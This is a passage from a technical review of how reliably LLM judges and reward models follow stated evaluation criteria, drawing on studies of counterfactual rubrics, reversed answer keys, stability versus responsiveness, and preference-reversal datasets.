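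The calculation assumes that all items are equally difficult, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is false in practice. If some pairs are easy and others hard, both items in a pair will be answered correctly more often than the formula predicts, so a high score is less impressive than it looks. Johnson and Marasović also recommend testing one feature at a time with pairs instead of larger bundles, which is a reason to score the counterfactual and the rewordings separately.

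The gap can also narrow while the judge gets worse. In the extreme case, a judge that gets every base item wrong has no gap. When Uyar told Llama more strictly to follow the rubric, its gap on BioRubric fell from 0.510 to 0.445, but its base accuracy also fell from 0.727 to 0.577 and its group criterion fidelity from 0.217 to 0.132. Among families with a correct base verdict, the share it judged correctly throughout fell from 30% to 23%.

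A judge can get a high group score by using a shortcut. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, gave each group of similar items the score of its worst member. They applied this to pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to, as when a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small. One trained model scored 89.7% on single sentences and 79.4% on pairs. Group scoring also lowers the chance level, from 50% to 25% for pairs and to about 6% for groups of four. But Elazar and colleagues note that a shortcut that works on every member of a group still gets full marks. In the BioRubric example about happiness and management, a judge could pass by finding the largest number in the rubric and choosing the biography that contains the word beside it.

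Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue in *Test-Time Matching* that group scores are too harsh. They studied models that match two images to two captions. The usual score requires every comparison to be correct, but they proposed requiring only that the correct pairing have a higher total score than the swapped one. On a standard test, this raised GPT-4.1's result from 69.75 to 91.38, although the new score is also easier to pass by luck, since random scores succeed half the time instead of one time in six.

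Their proposal, applied to a criterion family, would compare margins instead of verdicts. Let d_b be the judge's score for the base winner minus its score for the other text under the base criterion, and let d_c be the same difference under the counterfactual. Uyar's test requires d_b to be positive and d_c to be negative, while the matching test requires only that d_b is larger than d_c. A judge whose margin drops from 5 to 1 has responded to the new criterion but still picks the wrong winner. The drop is useful information for someone trying to repair the judge. But for someone deciding whether to use it, the verdict is wrong, because in use the judge applies one criterion at a time and there is no second margin to compare.

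### How often both faults occur in the same family

The published rates also reveal how many families fail in both ways, with a wrong verdict on the counterfactual and on at least one rewording. What follows is arithmetic on Uyar's figures and not a result he reports. Among families with a correct base verdict, the share that passes everything equals group criterion fidelity divided by base accuracy. It also equals one minus underreaction minus overreaction, plus the share j that fails in both ways, which the subtraction has counted twice. Rearranging gives

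j = (group criterion fidelity / base accuracy) − (sensitivity + invariance − 1)

For Qwen on BioRubric, 0.498 / 0.783 is 0.636, and 0.740 + 0.896 − 1 is also 0.636, so j is zero to three decimal places. Since the test set has exactly 600 families, the rounded rates can be converted back into whole numbers:

| Run on BioRubric | Base right | Failed only the counterfactual | Failed only a rewording | Failed both | Expected to fail both if unrelated |
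|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard prompt | 470 | 122 | 49 | 0 | 13 |
| Qwen, strict prompt | 518 | 78 | 38 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama, standard prompt | 436 | 208 | 57 | 41 | 56 |
| Llama, strict prompt | 346 | 155 | 59 | 53 | 67 |

Qwen never failed in both ways, under either prompt. One explanation is that it leans towards one of the two texts before the criterion takes effect, and that the criterion then pushes in the right direction but often too weakly. If m is the lean towards the base winner (negative if the judge prefers the other text), a rewording adds a push p to m, and the counterfactual subtracts a push q. The judge fails the rewording if m is below −p and fails the counterfactual if m is above q. If p and q are both positive, it can't fail both.

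The zeros fit another explanation equally well. Qwen may ignore the criterion in some families, so that it fails the counterfactual and passes the rewordings. In the others, it may follow the criterion but occasionally fail a rewording. The margins d_b and d_c could distinguish the two explanations. If the criterion affects the judge too weakly to change the verdict, the margin should still shrink under the counterfactual, but if the judge ignores the criterion, the margin should hardly move. The published rates don't include the margins.

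Neither explanation accounts for Llama's 41 and 53 double failures. In those families, its pick changed when the meaning stayed the same and didn't change when the meaning did. Llama's verdicts on BioRubric nearly always depended on which candidate came first, so small, erratic differences may have decided the winner once Uyar averaged the two orders.

### Editing the text under a fixed criterion

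Chen and colleagues, who edit scientific claims instead of the criterion, also measure responsiveness and stability as a pair. Some of their edits make a claim go beyond its evidence, for example by widening "older men" to "adults" or by deleting "may". Others change only the formatting, the register or the order of the clauses. If J(x) is the judge's verdict on text x, and T is an edit, the two measures are

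S = Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] for edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged

R = Pr[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)] for edits that change it

Chen and colleagues prove that a judge's stability (S) and responsiveness (R) don't limit each other. For any values s and r between 0 and 1, a hypothetical judge could keep its verdict with probability s after a harmless edit and change it with probability r after a meaningful one. The two rules apply to different pairs of texts, so they can't conflict, and the judge's profile (S, R) is exactly (s, r). No real judge works like this, and in practice the two rates may well be correlated. The proof shows only that stability doesn't logically determine responsiveness.

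A judge that always returns the same verdict has a profile of (1, 0), and one that changes its verdict after any edit has a profile of (0, 1). Both are useless, but a plain average gives each of them 0.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single score that rises with S and R can separate valid judges from useless ones like these, but their proof doesn't establish a claim that broad. The product S × R gives both useless judges zero, as does Uyar's group criterion fidelity. The better reason to report two numbers is that the product is the same for a judge at (0.9, 0.3) and one at (0.3, 0.9), even though they need different repairs.

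Comparing judges fairly also requires scoring responsiveness and stability separately, because a judge can become more stable by changing its scores less often, even when it should change them. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, by Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), contains an example. They tested judges on model answers with inserted errors and on answers with harmless edits, which weakens the claim by Chen and colleagues that earlier work on judges never measured responsiveness. Without a rubric, GPT-4-Turbo kept its score on 71% of the harmless edits and changed it for 43% of the long-form answers with inserted errors. With a rubric, it kept its score on 96% of the harmless edits but changed it for only 15% of those long-form answers. The rubric prompt used a three-point scale, on which a small drop in quality can easily leave the score unchanged.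 Someone who looked only at the harmless edits would conclude that the rubric had improved the judge.

Chen and colleagues deal with this by asking each judge for a graded score and applying their own cut-off to turn the scores into verdicts. Moving the cut-off raises either S or R and lowers the other, so they compare the judges at cut-offs where S is at least 0.90. Three human annotators decided which edits change the correct verdict, so that the test wouldn't just measure whether one model agrees with another.

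Across seven judges and four domains, average stability was 0.945 and average responsiveness was 0.319. The most responsive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56% of the meaningful edits, and the least responsive, Llama 4 Scout, on 9%. The judges changed their verdicts on 38% of edits that widened a claim, 26% of edits that made its wording more confident, and 21% of edits that deleted a hedge. These changes were not just noise, since harmless edits changed verdicts only about 5.5% of the time.

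Some of this evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. All seven judges are small or low-cost models, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones. The matching is rough, because stability at the chosen cut-offs ranges from 0.906 to 0.979 and one judge had only two usable cut-offs. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same grade on a repeat only 41% of the time. The stability figure also excludes edits that lengthen a sentence, because the annotators couldn't agree on whether these were harmless. Chen and colleagues suggest that majority votes and repeated sampling won't improve responsiveness, but they hadn't yet tested this. They also didn't test the abstract's claim that an instruction to be accurate affects the two kinds of overclaiming in opposite ways.

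Separate measures can also rank the same judges differently. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) ranked five judges of edited images on invariance, agreement and stability. When it compared the rankings, 8 of 20 pairwise orderings reversed, while 10 would be expected if the measures were unrelated. Five judges are too few to establish how weakly the measures are related, but one judge came last on invariance and first on stability.

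### What each kind of edit can detect

Chen and colleagues test responsiveness by editing the text, which shows whether a judge can detect a quality. Editing the criterion instead tests criterion sensitivity, which is whether the judge's instructions determine which quality it looks for. A judge that penalises overclaiming whatever its prompt asks for would score perfectly on Chen and colleagues' test, because overclaiming happens to be the criterion there, but it would fail if given a different one. Uyar's families would reveal this failure. Conversely, a judge may switch correctly between "more topics" and "fewer topics" and still overlook a deleted "may".

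The formulas also differ in that S and R measure only whether the verdict changed, while sensitivity and invariance require it to be correct as well. With two possible verdicts, a judge that is always wrong has a perfect (1, 1) profile on S and R, because its verdict changes exactly when the correct one does. An evaluator who uses S and R therefore still needs to report accuracy.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) come close to combining the two approaches in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* They designed 18 types of edit, each aimed at a particular aspect of quality, and found that language models confuse evaluation criteria with one another. A judge with this fault could detect that a text has become worse but lower the wrong score.

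### Labels that surface form can predict

Ordinary validation hasn't exposed how many meaningful changes judges miss. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the labels, many of which they could reproduce with predictors that used only surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. The predictors' accuracy varied between label sets, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Label set | Labels reproduced from surface form |
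|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

The paper's range of 55% to 67% covers only four of the five public sets, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, rates single replies and so has no pairwise figure. RM-Bench did best, probably because its designers wrote every answer in three styles and crossed them, so that style couldn't predict the label. According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench's designers took the simpler precaution of trying to keep preferred answers from being longer than rejected ones, but this made the rule "pick the shorter answer" right on 59.7% of pairs.

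The predictors learned from other labels in the same set, an advantage that a judge lacks. They did much worse when Chen and colleagues moved them from one set to another, which was possible for only two combinations. The result still shows that a judge could reach 67% on MT-Bench without understanding the answers, though not that judges rely on length or punctuation. Agreement should therefore count as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds this level.

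Criterion families remove this weakness because a predictor that uses only the two texts can't be right under both the base criterion and the counterfactual.

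## What happens to verdicts when the criterion changes

The two judges in Uyar's study nearly always changed their verdict when the answer key changed, but they often kept it when the weights in a rubric changed. The table gives their results under the ordinary prompt, with 600 families in each row. Uyar published 95% intervals only for the gap, and these come from resampling the families.

| Collection | Judge | Base accuracy | Group criterion fidelity | Fidelity gap (95% interval) | Underreaction | Overreaction |
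|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-Key | Qwen2.5-14B | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.017 (0.007 to 0.027) | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| QA-Key | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.028 (0.015 to 0.042) | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| BioRubric | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.783 | 0.498 | 0.285 (0.250 to 0.322) | 0.260 | 0.104 |
| BioRubric | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.727 | 0.217 | 0.510 (0.468 to 0.550) | 0.571 | 0.225 |

Both judges got every base item in QA-Key right, so an ordinary test would find no errors. But they failed 27 families between them, and in 26 of those the mistake came under the counterfactual key.

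Underreaction exceeds overreaction in all four rows. A judge can get the base item right by applying the criterion or because something else pushes it toward the winning text. Rewording the criterion doesn't change which text should win, so that other influence still pushes the judge toward the right verdict. The counterfactual criterion makes the other text the winner, so the same influence now pushes the judge toward the wrong verdict.

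Scattered mistakes would tend to produce the opposite pattern, so the judges' mistakes probably had a systematic cause, but the rates aren't enough to identify it. It could be the model's knowledge of the facts, a general preference for one of the texts, confusion between criteria, or trouble reading the weights. These causes would lead to different failures, and other studies provide evidence on some of them.

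### Criteria that contradict the model's knowledge

The question about the currency of Sao Tome and Principe is the clearest case of knowledge overriding a criterion. Uyar replaced the dobra in the key with the Eastern Caribbean dollar, but Qwen still chose the dobra under all four criteria and in both candidate orders, so neither the wording nor the order can explain the error. In a manual audit, Uyar classed seven of Qwen's ten failed QA-Key families as direct failures to follow the key, but only four of Llama's 17. Llama's other 13 failures were due to the order of the candidates.

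In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of conflict on a larger scale. They gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and one candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct. For each question they also prepared a false reference and a second candidate that matched it. Every judge graded both candidates against each reference, and the right verdict depended only on whether the candidate matched the reference.

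The false references came in two main kinds. A "random swap" used another answer of the same broad type, such as a different person, from the same set of questions. A "plausible swap" used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. The losses were largest on SciQ, a set of science questions, where accuracy changed as follows:

| Judge | Random swap: original to false reference | Plausible swap: original to false reference |
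|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% to 36.2% | 92.0% to 78.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% to 35.1% | 84.7% to 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% to 49.8% | 99.1% to 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% to 49.3% | 91.7% to 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B with extended reasoning | 99.0% to 85.2% | 99.2% to 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% to 95.3% | 99.4% to 98.1% |

A judge that relied only on its own knowledge would score 0% after a swap, because it would reject the candidate that matches the false reference and accept the one that doesn't. Accuracy fell most on candidates that matched the false reference, so much of the drop came from wrongful rejections. But a judge that rejected every candidate would still score 50%. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 35.1%, so it must also have accepted at least 30% of the candidates that contradicted its reference.

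Further experiments suggest that the judges' own knowledge causes the loss of accuracy. Lee and colleagues found questions that a judge answered differently from the original reference, and made the judge's answer the new reference. The loss almost disappeared, so the judges could work with a replaced reference when it matched their own answer. False references that named famous people reduced accuracy more than ones that named obscure people. Losses were also larger for questions about stable facts than for questions whose answers change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

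Plausibility also seems to matter. A random swap can make the reference absurd. For example, one question about the best goalkeeper had the reference answer Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A judge could assume that such a reference is a clerical error, which would help explain why plausible swaps did much less damage, even though they also contradicted what the judges would have answered.

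It may also help explain why Uyar's judges did so well on QA-Key. His counterfactual keys replaced one currency with another, so they were never absurd. His judges also had to choose between two candidates, one of which repeated the key. Qwen2.5-14B failed fewer than 2% of those families, while the larger 32- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models lost 49 and 58 points on random SciQ swaps.

Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges still have this weakness. Within model families, larger judges did little better, and Qwen-2.5-32B was more vulnerable than the 7-billion-parameter version. Their results for GPT-5 are more encouraging, since it lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. Extended reasoning also helped Qwen-3-30B a lot. The evidence that a judge's knowledge overrides a reference is strong for the older judges and for those that answer without reasoning at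 length, but weak for the best judge tested.

BioRubric's pairs contain no such conflict, so most of the failures there need another explanation.

### One preference for every criterion

A judge might pick the text it prefers overall, whatever the criterion. Xiong and colleagues test this most directly with Multi-Crit, a set of 425 prompts and 1,425 human preferences. Nine doctoral students compared answers to questions about images on one criterion at a time. The criteria include completeness, factual accuracy and expressiveness for 299 open-ended prompts, such as requests for captions, and logic and concision for 126 reasoning prompts. On 315 of the 425 prompts, the answer people preferred depended on the criterion.

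Xiong and colleagues score the judges with three measures:

- Pluralistic accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge agrees with people on every criterion.
- Trade-off sensitivity is the share of conflicted prompts on which the judge picks different winners for at least one pair of criteria that divided people.
- The conflict matching rate is the share of all such pairs on which the judge gets both winners right.

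Suppose people prefer answer A for logic and accuracy, and answer B for concision. A judge that picks A for all three criteria scores zero on all three measures, although it is right on two of the criteria. A judge that picks A for logic and B for accuracy and concision fails pluralistic accuracy because it is wrong on one criterion. It passes trade-off sensitivity because, like people, it picks A for logic and B for concision. It matches that conflict but misses the other one, between accuracy and concision.

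OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, had the highest pluralistic accuracy of the 25 models. It agreed with people on every criterion for 32.78% of the open-ended prompts and 53.17% of the reasoning prompts. These low figures mostly reflect ordinary errors on single criteria. The model was right on 69.7% of individual open-ended judgments, and a prompt has about 3.3 criteria, so if its errors were independent, it would get every criterion right on about 30% of prompts. The same calculation for the reasoning prompts gives about 49%. The set is also harder than a typical one because Xiong and colleagues discarded pairs on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality.

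Conflicts are more informative, because a judge that applies a single overall preference can never match one. The last column below estimates the share of conflicts each judge would match if its errors were independent, which is the square of its average accuracy.

| Judge | Prompts | Accuracy on single criteria | Trade-off sensitivity | Conflicts matched | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
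| o4-mini | Open-ended | 69.7% | 64.6% | 43.1% | 49% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 80.9% | 83.5% | 65.8% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Open-ended | 54.4% | 36.1% | 17.3% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Reasoning | 55.3% | 66.1% | 25.6% | 31% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | Open-ended | 55.2% | 16.5% | 8.4% | 30% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | Reasoning | 59.5% | 22.0% | 13.2% | 35% |

o4-mini shows a slight sign of an overall preference on open-ended prompts and none on reasoning prompts. UnifiedReward-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained further to act as a judge, matched far fewer conflicts than its accuracy would predict. On most prompts where people's preferred response changed with the criterion, it chose the same response under all of those criteria. Its accuracy on single criteria was about the same as the original model's or slightly better, so a test that reported only accuracy would have missed the change.

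Xiong and colleagues attribute the weakness of such specialised judges to training on a single overall preference for each pair. UnifiedReward-7B's results fit that explanation, but R1-Reward, built on the same base model, did better than that base model on the open-ended trade-offs (45.6% against 36.1%) and slightly worse on the reasoning ones. Training on overall preferences can apparently make a judge less responsive to its criterion, but it doesn't always.

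### Confusion between criteria

A judge can also respond to a criterion other than the one in its prompt. In 2024, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to grade summaries separately for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. Its scores for the four qualities mostly correlated more strongly with each other than human experts' scores did. Sometimes its scores for one quality agreed better with the experts' scores for a different quality than with their scores for the same one. The researchers also found mentions of other qualities in the model's explanations of its fluency scores.

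A judge that scored every criterion from one general impression would also produce high correlations, so Hu and colleagues used their targeted edits to test more directly whether judges confuse criteria. Misspelling some words in a summary should lower its score for grammar but not for informativeness. Deleting a sentence should lower its score for informativeness but not for grammar. Because earlier definitions overlapped and even human graders had mixed them up, they also read about 300 papers and wrote clear definitions for 11 qualities. GPT-4 and Prometheus, an open model trained for grading, still confused the criteria.

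This result is dated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and the Multi-Crit results suggest that stronger judges can separate at least some criteria. Confusing criteria also seems an unlikely cause of errors on BioRubric, whose criterion concerns two named facts rather than a broad quality such as fluency.

### Judges that fail almost everything

When Bagaria and colleagues reversed HealthBench rubric items and kept the replies the same, the judge's verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases for replies written by Gemma and 32.2% for replies written by Llama. These rates are harder to interpret because a judge that grades one reply at a time can favour a particular verdict as well as a particular text.

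The judge failed 82.4% of Gemma's replies and 64.7% of Llama's on both versions of the item. If each reversed item is a strict complement of the original, exactly half of all verdicts should be passes. The published counts imply that only 9% of verdicts were passes for Gemma and 19% for Llama. With so few passes, few verdicts can flip between versions. If the verdicts on the two versions were unrelated, the same pass rates would produce flips in about 17% and 33% of cases, almost exactly what Bagaria and colleagues observed.

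The counts therefore give no evidence that reversing an item moved the verdict in the right direction, or that the judge stuck to its original assessment of a reply. The main fault was a strong tendency to mark replies as failing, which may have been partly due to reversed items that were not strict complements of the originals.

The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, was also very weak. It was half the size of Uyar's Qwen model and struggled even with the original rubrics. For each of 493 rubric items, Bagaria and colleagues had Mistral-7B write one reply that satisfied the item and another that violated it. The judge passed 59% of the replies that should have passed and 40% of those that should have failed, so it was right about 60% of the time. Badly written replies may explain some of these errors. Bagaria and colleagues state that the problem "is not a model capacity limitation", but an experiment with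 a single small judge can't support that claim.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the rubric item alone. On HealthBench, its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, depending on which model wrote the replies. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on passes and fails, so always predicting "fail" scores 50%.) They warn that verdicts may depend on how a rubric is phrased instead of on the reply.

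The verdicts may be predictable from the rubric because some requirements are harder to meet than others, and an item's text shows how hard it is. Nearly every reply to a medical question will advise seeing a doctor, and few will name the correct starting dose of a second-line drug, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be predictable. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and ran the reversal tests to rule it out, but those tests have the problems described above. It would be more worrying if the classifier predicted the judge's mistakes, but checking that would require independent labels for the replies.

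### Trouble reading the weights

BioRubric demands more of a judge than QA-Key, where the judge has to notice which candidate repeats the answer key. BioRubric uses a weighted rubric, so the judge has to match each fact with its weight and compare the numbers. Trouble with this step would explain why both judges got every base item right on QA-Key but only 78% and 73% on BioRubric.

Misread rubrics could also explain much of Qwen's underreaction. Suppose a judge misreads some rubrics in the same way however they are worded. If it reads the base rubric correctly, it will usually read the rewordings correctly too, but it may still misread the counterfactual. Its criterion sensitivity would then be close to its base accuracy, and its invariance would be higher. Qwen's figures of 0.740, 0.783 and 0.896 fit this pattern fairly well.

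Llama's figures don't fit a judge that merely reads weights badly. Such a judge should be about equally accurate on the base and counterfactual rubrics, because both contain the same kind of weights. Llama got 436 of the 600 base items right (72.7%), and in 187 of those families it also got the counterfactual right. Even if it was right on the counterfactual in all 164 remaining families, its accuracy there would be only 58.5%. Either something favoured the base winner or the base rubric was easier to apply.

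We can't tell from the published results what drove the verdicts when judges didn't follow the criterion, partly because the order of the candidates affected so many verdicts. Uyar audited 50 BioRubric failures for each judge and classed 15 of Qwen's and three of Llama's as direct failures to follow the rubric. These counts are low by design, because he labelled a failure "order effect" whenever both labels applied. But he rejects the simple explanation that judges mostly set their criteria aside in favour of their own beliefs.

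### Evidence that judges follow their rubrics

Two recent studies of stronger models found that the rubric influenced verdicts far more than the choice of judge did. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Small and mid-sized models from two families wrote and graded the answers at three levels of reasoning effort. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges for 0.2%. The much more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave almost the same scores as the cheaper judges.

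Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. He measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers rather than between judges. It was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 without the detailed criteria and score levels. When he also removed the official answer, it fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The judges could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question that they could solve themselves, but much less well on questions where the answer could only be checked against the official one.

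This is good evidence that the judges were using the answer key, but it is less clear whether they were using the criteria. Lin concludes that the criteria were redundant once the judge had the official answer, but a judge that ignored the criteria would produce the same result. Changing the criteria so that different answers deserved the marks would distinguish these two explanations, but he didn't try that. The official answers were also genuine, so the judges never had to follow a key that contradicted what they had learned.

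High agreement between judges is weak evidence of accuracy. Lin had no human examiners to compare the judges with, although the judges gave zero to every empty answer sheet and nearly full marks to the official answers. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that when current judges read identical criteria with graded levels, they agreed more with each other than with human labels.

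Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had judges grade security reports on simulated cloud systems under different rubrics. The researchers had planted the flaws in these systems, so they knew which reports were correct. A report passed only if the judge answered yes to every check in the rubric. Under six checks that the researchers wrote by hand, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 passed between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports. Under 12 checks that Opus wrote for the same systems, they passed between 0% and 4.2%.

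Nearly all the machine-written checks that failed correct reports required something the task did not. One required the report to recommend disabling anonymous access, when the task was only to find problems. A judge that reads such a check literally should fail a report with no recommendations, so the sharp drop in the pass rate shows that the judges followed the rubric. Presenting the same checks as a paragraph, or scoring each from 1 to 5, changed the pass rate by only a few points.

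The judges differed much more when the rubric left the standard open. On a generic five-point scale where only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. With no rubric, every judge passed every correct report, but Sonnet also passed every report that missed a planted problem.

The effect was smaller on texts with human labels. On RAGTruth, a set of answers and summaries based on source passages, ten generic checks cut the pass rate of faithful responses from 80.6% to 41.2%. On SummEdits, a set of summaries, they cut it from 91.1% to 76.7%.

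#### Why accuracy hides a rubric that is too strict

Asgari and colleagues explain how a rubric that fails nearly everything can look good in validation. Evaluators often build test sets by planting defects, so most of the texts are flawed. If a share f of the texts is flawed, then

accuracy = f × (share of flawed texts caught) + (1 − f) × (share of correct texts passed)

One machine-written rubric caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. Its accuracy is 52% on a balanced set, about the same as guessing, but 89% on a set where 90% of the reports are flawed. The handwritten rubric caught 83.3% of flawed reports and passed 97.2% of correct ones, so its accuracy is 90% on the balanced set and 85% on the second. An evaluator who compared accuracy only on the second set would wrongly choose the machine-written rubric.

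Here accuracy hides a judge that closely follows a criterion nobody wants, the opposite of the problem in Uyar's study.

#### How far this answers the earlier findings

The two sets of results are compatible. Checking whether a report contains a recommendation is much simpler than comparing two biographies, and the Claude 5.5 models are about two years newer than Uyar's judges. Either difference could explain why the Claude models' verdicts depended so much more on the rubric, and none of the studies varies one while holding the other fixed. Adding demands to a rubric is also an easier test than reversing it, because the judge only has to find an unmet requirement and never has to prefer a text it would otherwise have rejected.

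None of these studies tests a 2026 frontier judge with a reversed criterion. The closest is GPT-5, from August 2025, which followed false answer keys almost perfectly. Pan and colleagues' results for GPT-6.1-sol under an explicit rule also suggest that current models can follow a precise instruction. Such models would probably show a much smaller gap on BioRubric. Their behavior under vaguer criteria, where the judge has to decide what counts as clearer or more helpful, is harder to predict from this evidence.

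## Reward models, with and without a stated criterion

An ordinary reward model takes only a prompt x and a reply y and returns a score, r(x, y). Grading the same replies by a different standard requires training a new model or putting the standard in the prompt.

### How pairwise preferences become a score

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small output layer to a language model. They train it on pairs of replies in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores to these choices:

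P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the raw score isn't an absolute measure of quality, because only the difference between two scores matters. Adding ten points to the score of every reply to a prompt would leave all the probabilities unchanged. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a score of −14.5, which is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other replies to the same prompt.

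The score also blends whatever standards the annotators used. Suppose 70% of them prefer the thorough reply in a pair and 30% prefer the brief one. The formula fits best when σ of the gap between the two replies' scores is 0.7, so the gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The model would learn the same moderate preference for the thorough reply if the annotators all shared one standard but split 70/30 because the pair was hard to judge.

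### Why a fixed score is right half the time

Suppose reply A should win under one criterion and reply B under another. The model compares r(x, A) with r(x, B) in both cases, so unless the scores are tied, it picks the same reply both times, like the judge that ignored its criterion when comparing leaflets. It is right in exactly one of the two cases, so its accuracy on such pairs of cases is 50%.

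Better training data can't change this. Neither can averaging several reward models, because the average still depends only on x and y.

Putting the criterion c in the prompt removes the limit, because the score r((x, c), y) can then change with the criterion. Tests must still show whether it changes in the right way.

### Inferring the criterion and judging by it

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues directly test whether reward models follow a stated criterion. They split a reward model's work into two steps, working out which criterion the user has in mind and then judging the replies by it.

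Let Δ_c be the true margin between two replies under the intended criterion c, and let Δ̂_c be the model's margin under the same criterion. If the model wrongly assumes criterion ĉ, then

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term on the right is the error in judging by the correct criterion, and the second is the effect of assuming the wrong one. The proof adds and subtracts Δ̂_c on the left and applies the triangle inequality. Suppose the true margin is +2, the model's margin under the correct criterion would be +1.5, and its margin under the criterion it assumes is −1. The total error is 3, of which 0.5 comes from judging and 2.5 from the wrong assumption.

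When a prompt leaves several criteria z possible, with true probabilities p(z) and estimated probabilities p̂(z), the bound becomes

Σ p(z) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

Stating the criterion removes the second sum, so the model only has to judge well. But an ordinary reward model gives the same margin d under every criterion. If the true margins under two opposed criteria are +m and −m, its errors are |m − d| and |−m − d|, which add up to at least 2m for any d. This is the half-right argument again, with margins instead of verdicts.

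### The preference-reversal data

To test judging on its own, Pitis and colleagues built the Reasonable Preference Reversal dataset, which has more than 20,000 examples arranged in pairs. The two examples in a pair share the same prompt and the same two replies, but differ in the criterion and in which reply wins.

The data began with 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo received six categories from a list of 40, such as scientific rigor or humor. It wrote two specific criteria and two good replies, so that one reply would clearly win under each criterion. It was told to write criteria about different qualities rather than direct opposites. A further prompt told the model to screen the results and reject doubtful cases. In a second version of the data, a scenario describing why the user is asking replaces the criterion.

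One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Its first criterion favours nutritional facts and history, and its second favours the economic impact on the food industry. In a small check, people agreed with 97% of the criteria labels and 95% of the scenario labels. Pitis and colleagues acknowledged that labels this clear make the test easy. In the pizza example, a model could pass by picking the reply that repeats the word "economic".

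The table gives accuracy on the 1,000 test pairs and on Preference Bench, an older set that also states a criterion for each item. UltraRM and Mistral RM are ordinary reward models that received the criterion in the prompt. Prometheus-2 was trained to grade using rubrics. Pitis and colleagues made Mistral CARM by further training Mistral RM on about 34,000 examples, including their reversal pairs.

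| Model | Reversal pairs, no criterion | With criterion | With scenario | Preference Bench, no criterion | With criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 50.3% | 79.9% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 89.4% | 91.5% |
| Mistral CARM (7B) | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 91.6% | 92.9% |
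| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% | 85.4% | 86.0% |

Without a criterion, every model scored close to 50% on the reversal pairs, as predicted. Tied scores, or testing only one member of some pairs, could explain the small departures from 50%. On Preference Bench, hiding the criterion barely changed accuracy. Prometheus-2 reached 95.0% without it, so its 95.1% with the criterion is not evidence that it used the criterion.

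The ordinary reward models did surprisingly well when the prompt included the criterion, but single-example accuracy is a lenient measure. If Mistral RM's 74.9% accuracy on scenarios covers both members of each pair, the model judged both correctly in roughly 50% to 75% of pairs.

Further training brought Mistral CARM close to a perfect score on data like its training data. It also raised the model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7% on Multifaceted Bench, which other researchers built from varied system prompts. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models' general performance, accuracy without a criterion rose from 81.8% to 83.8%.

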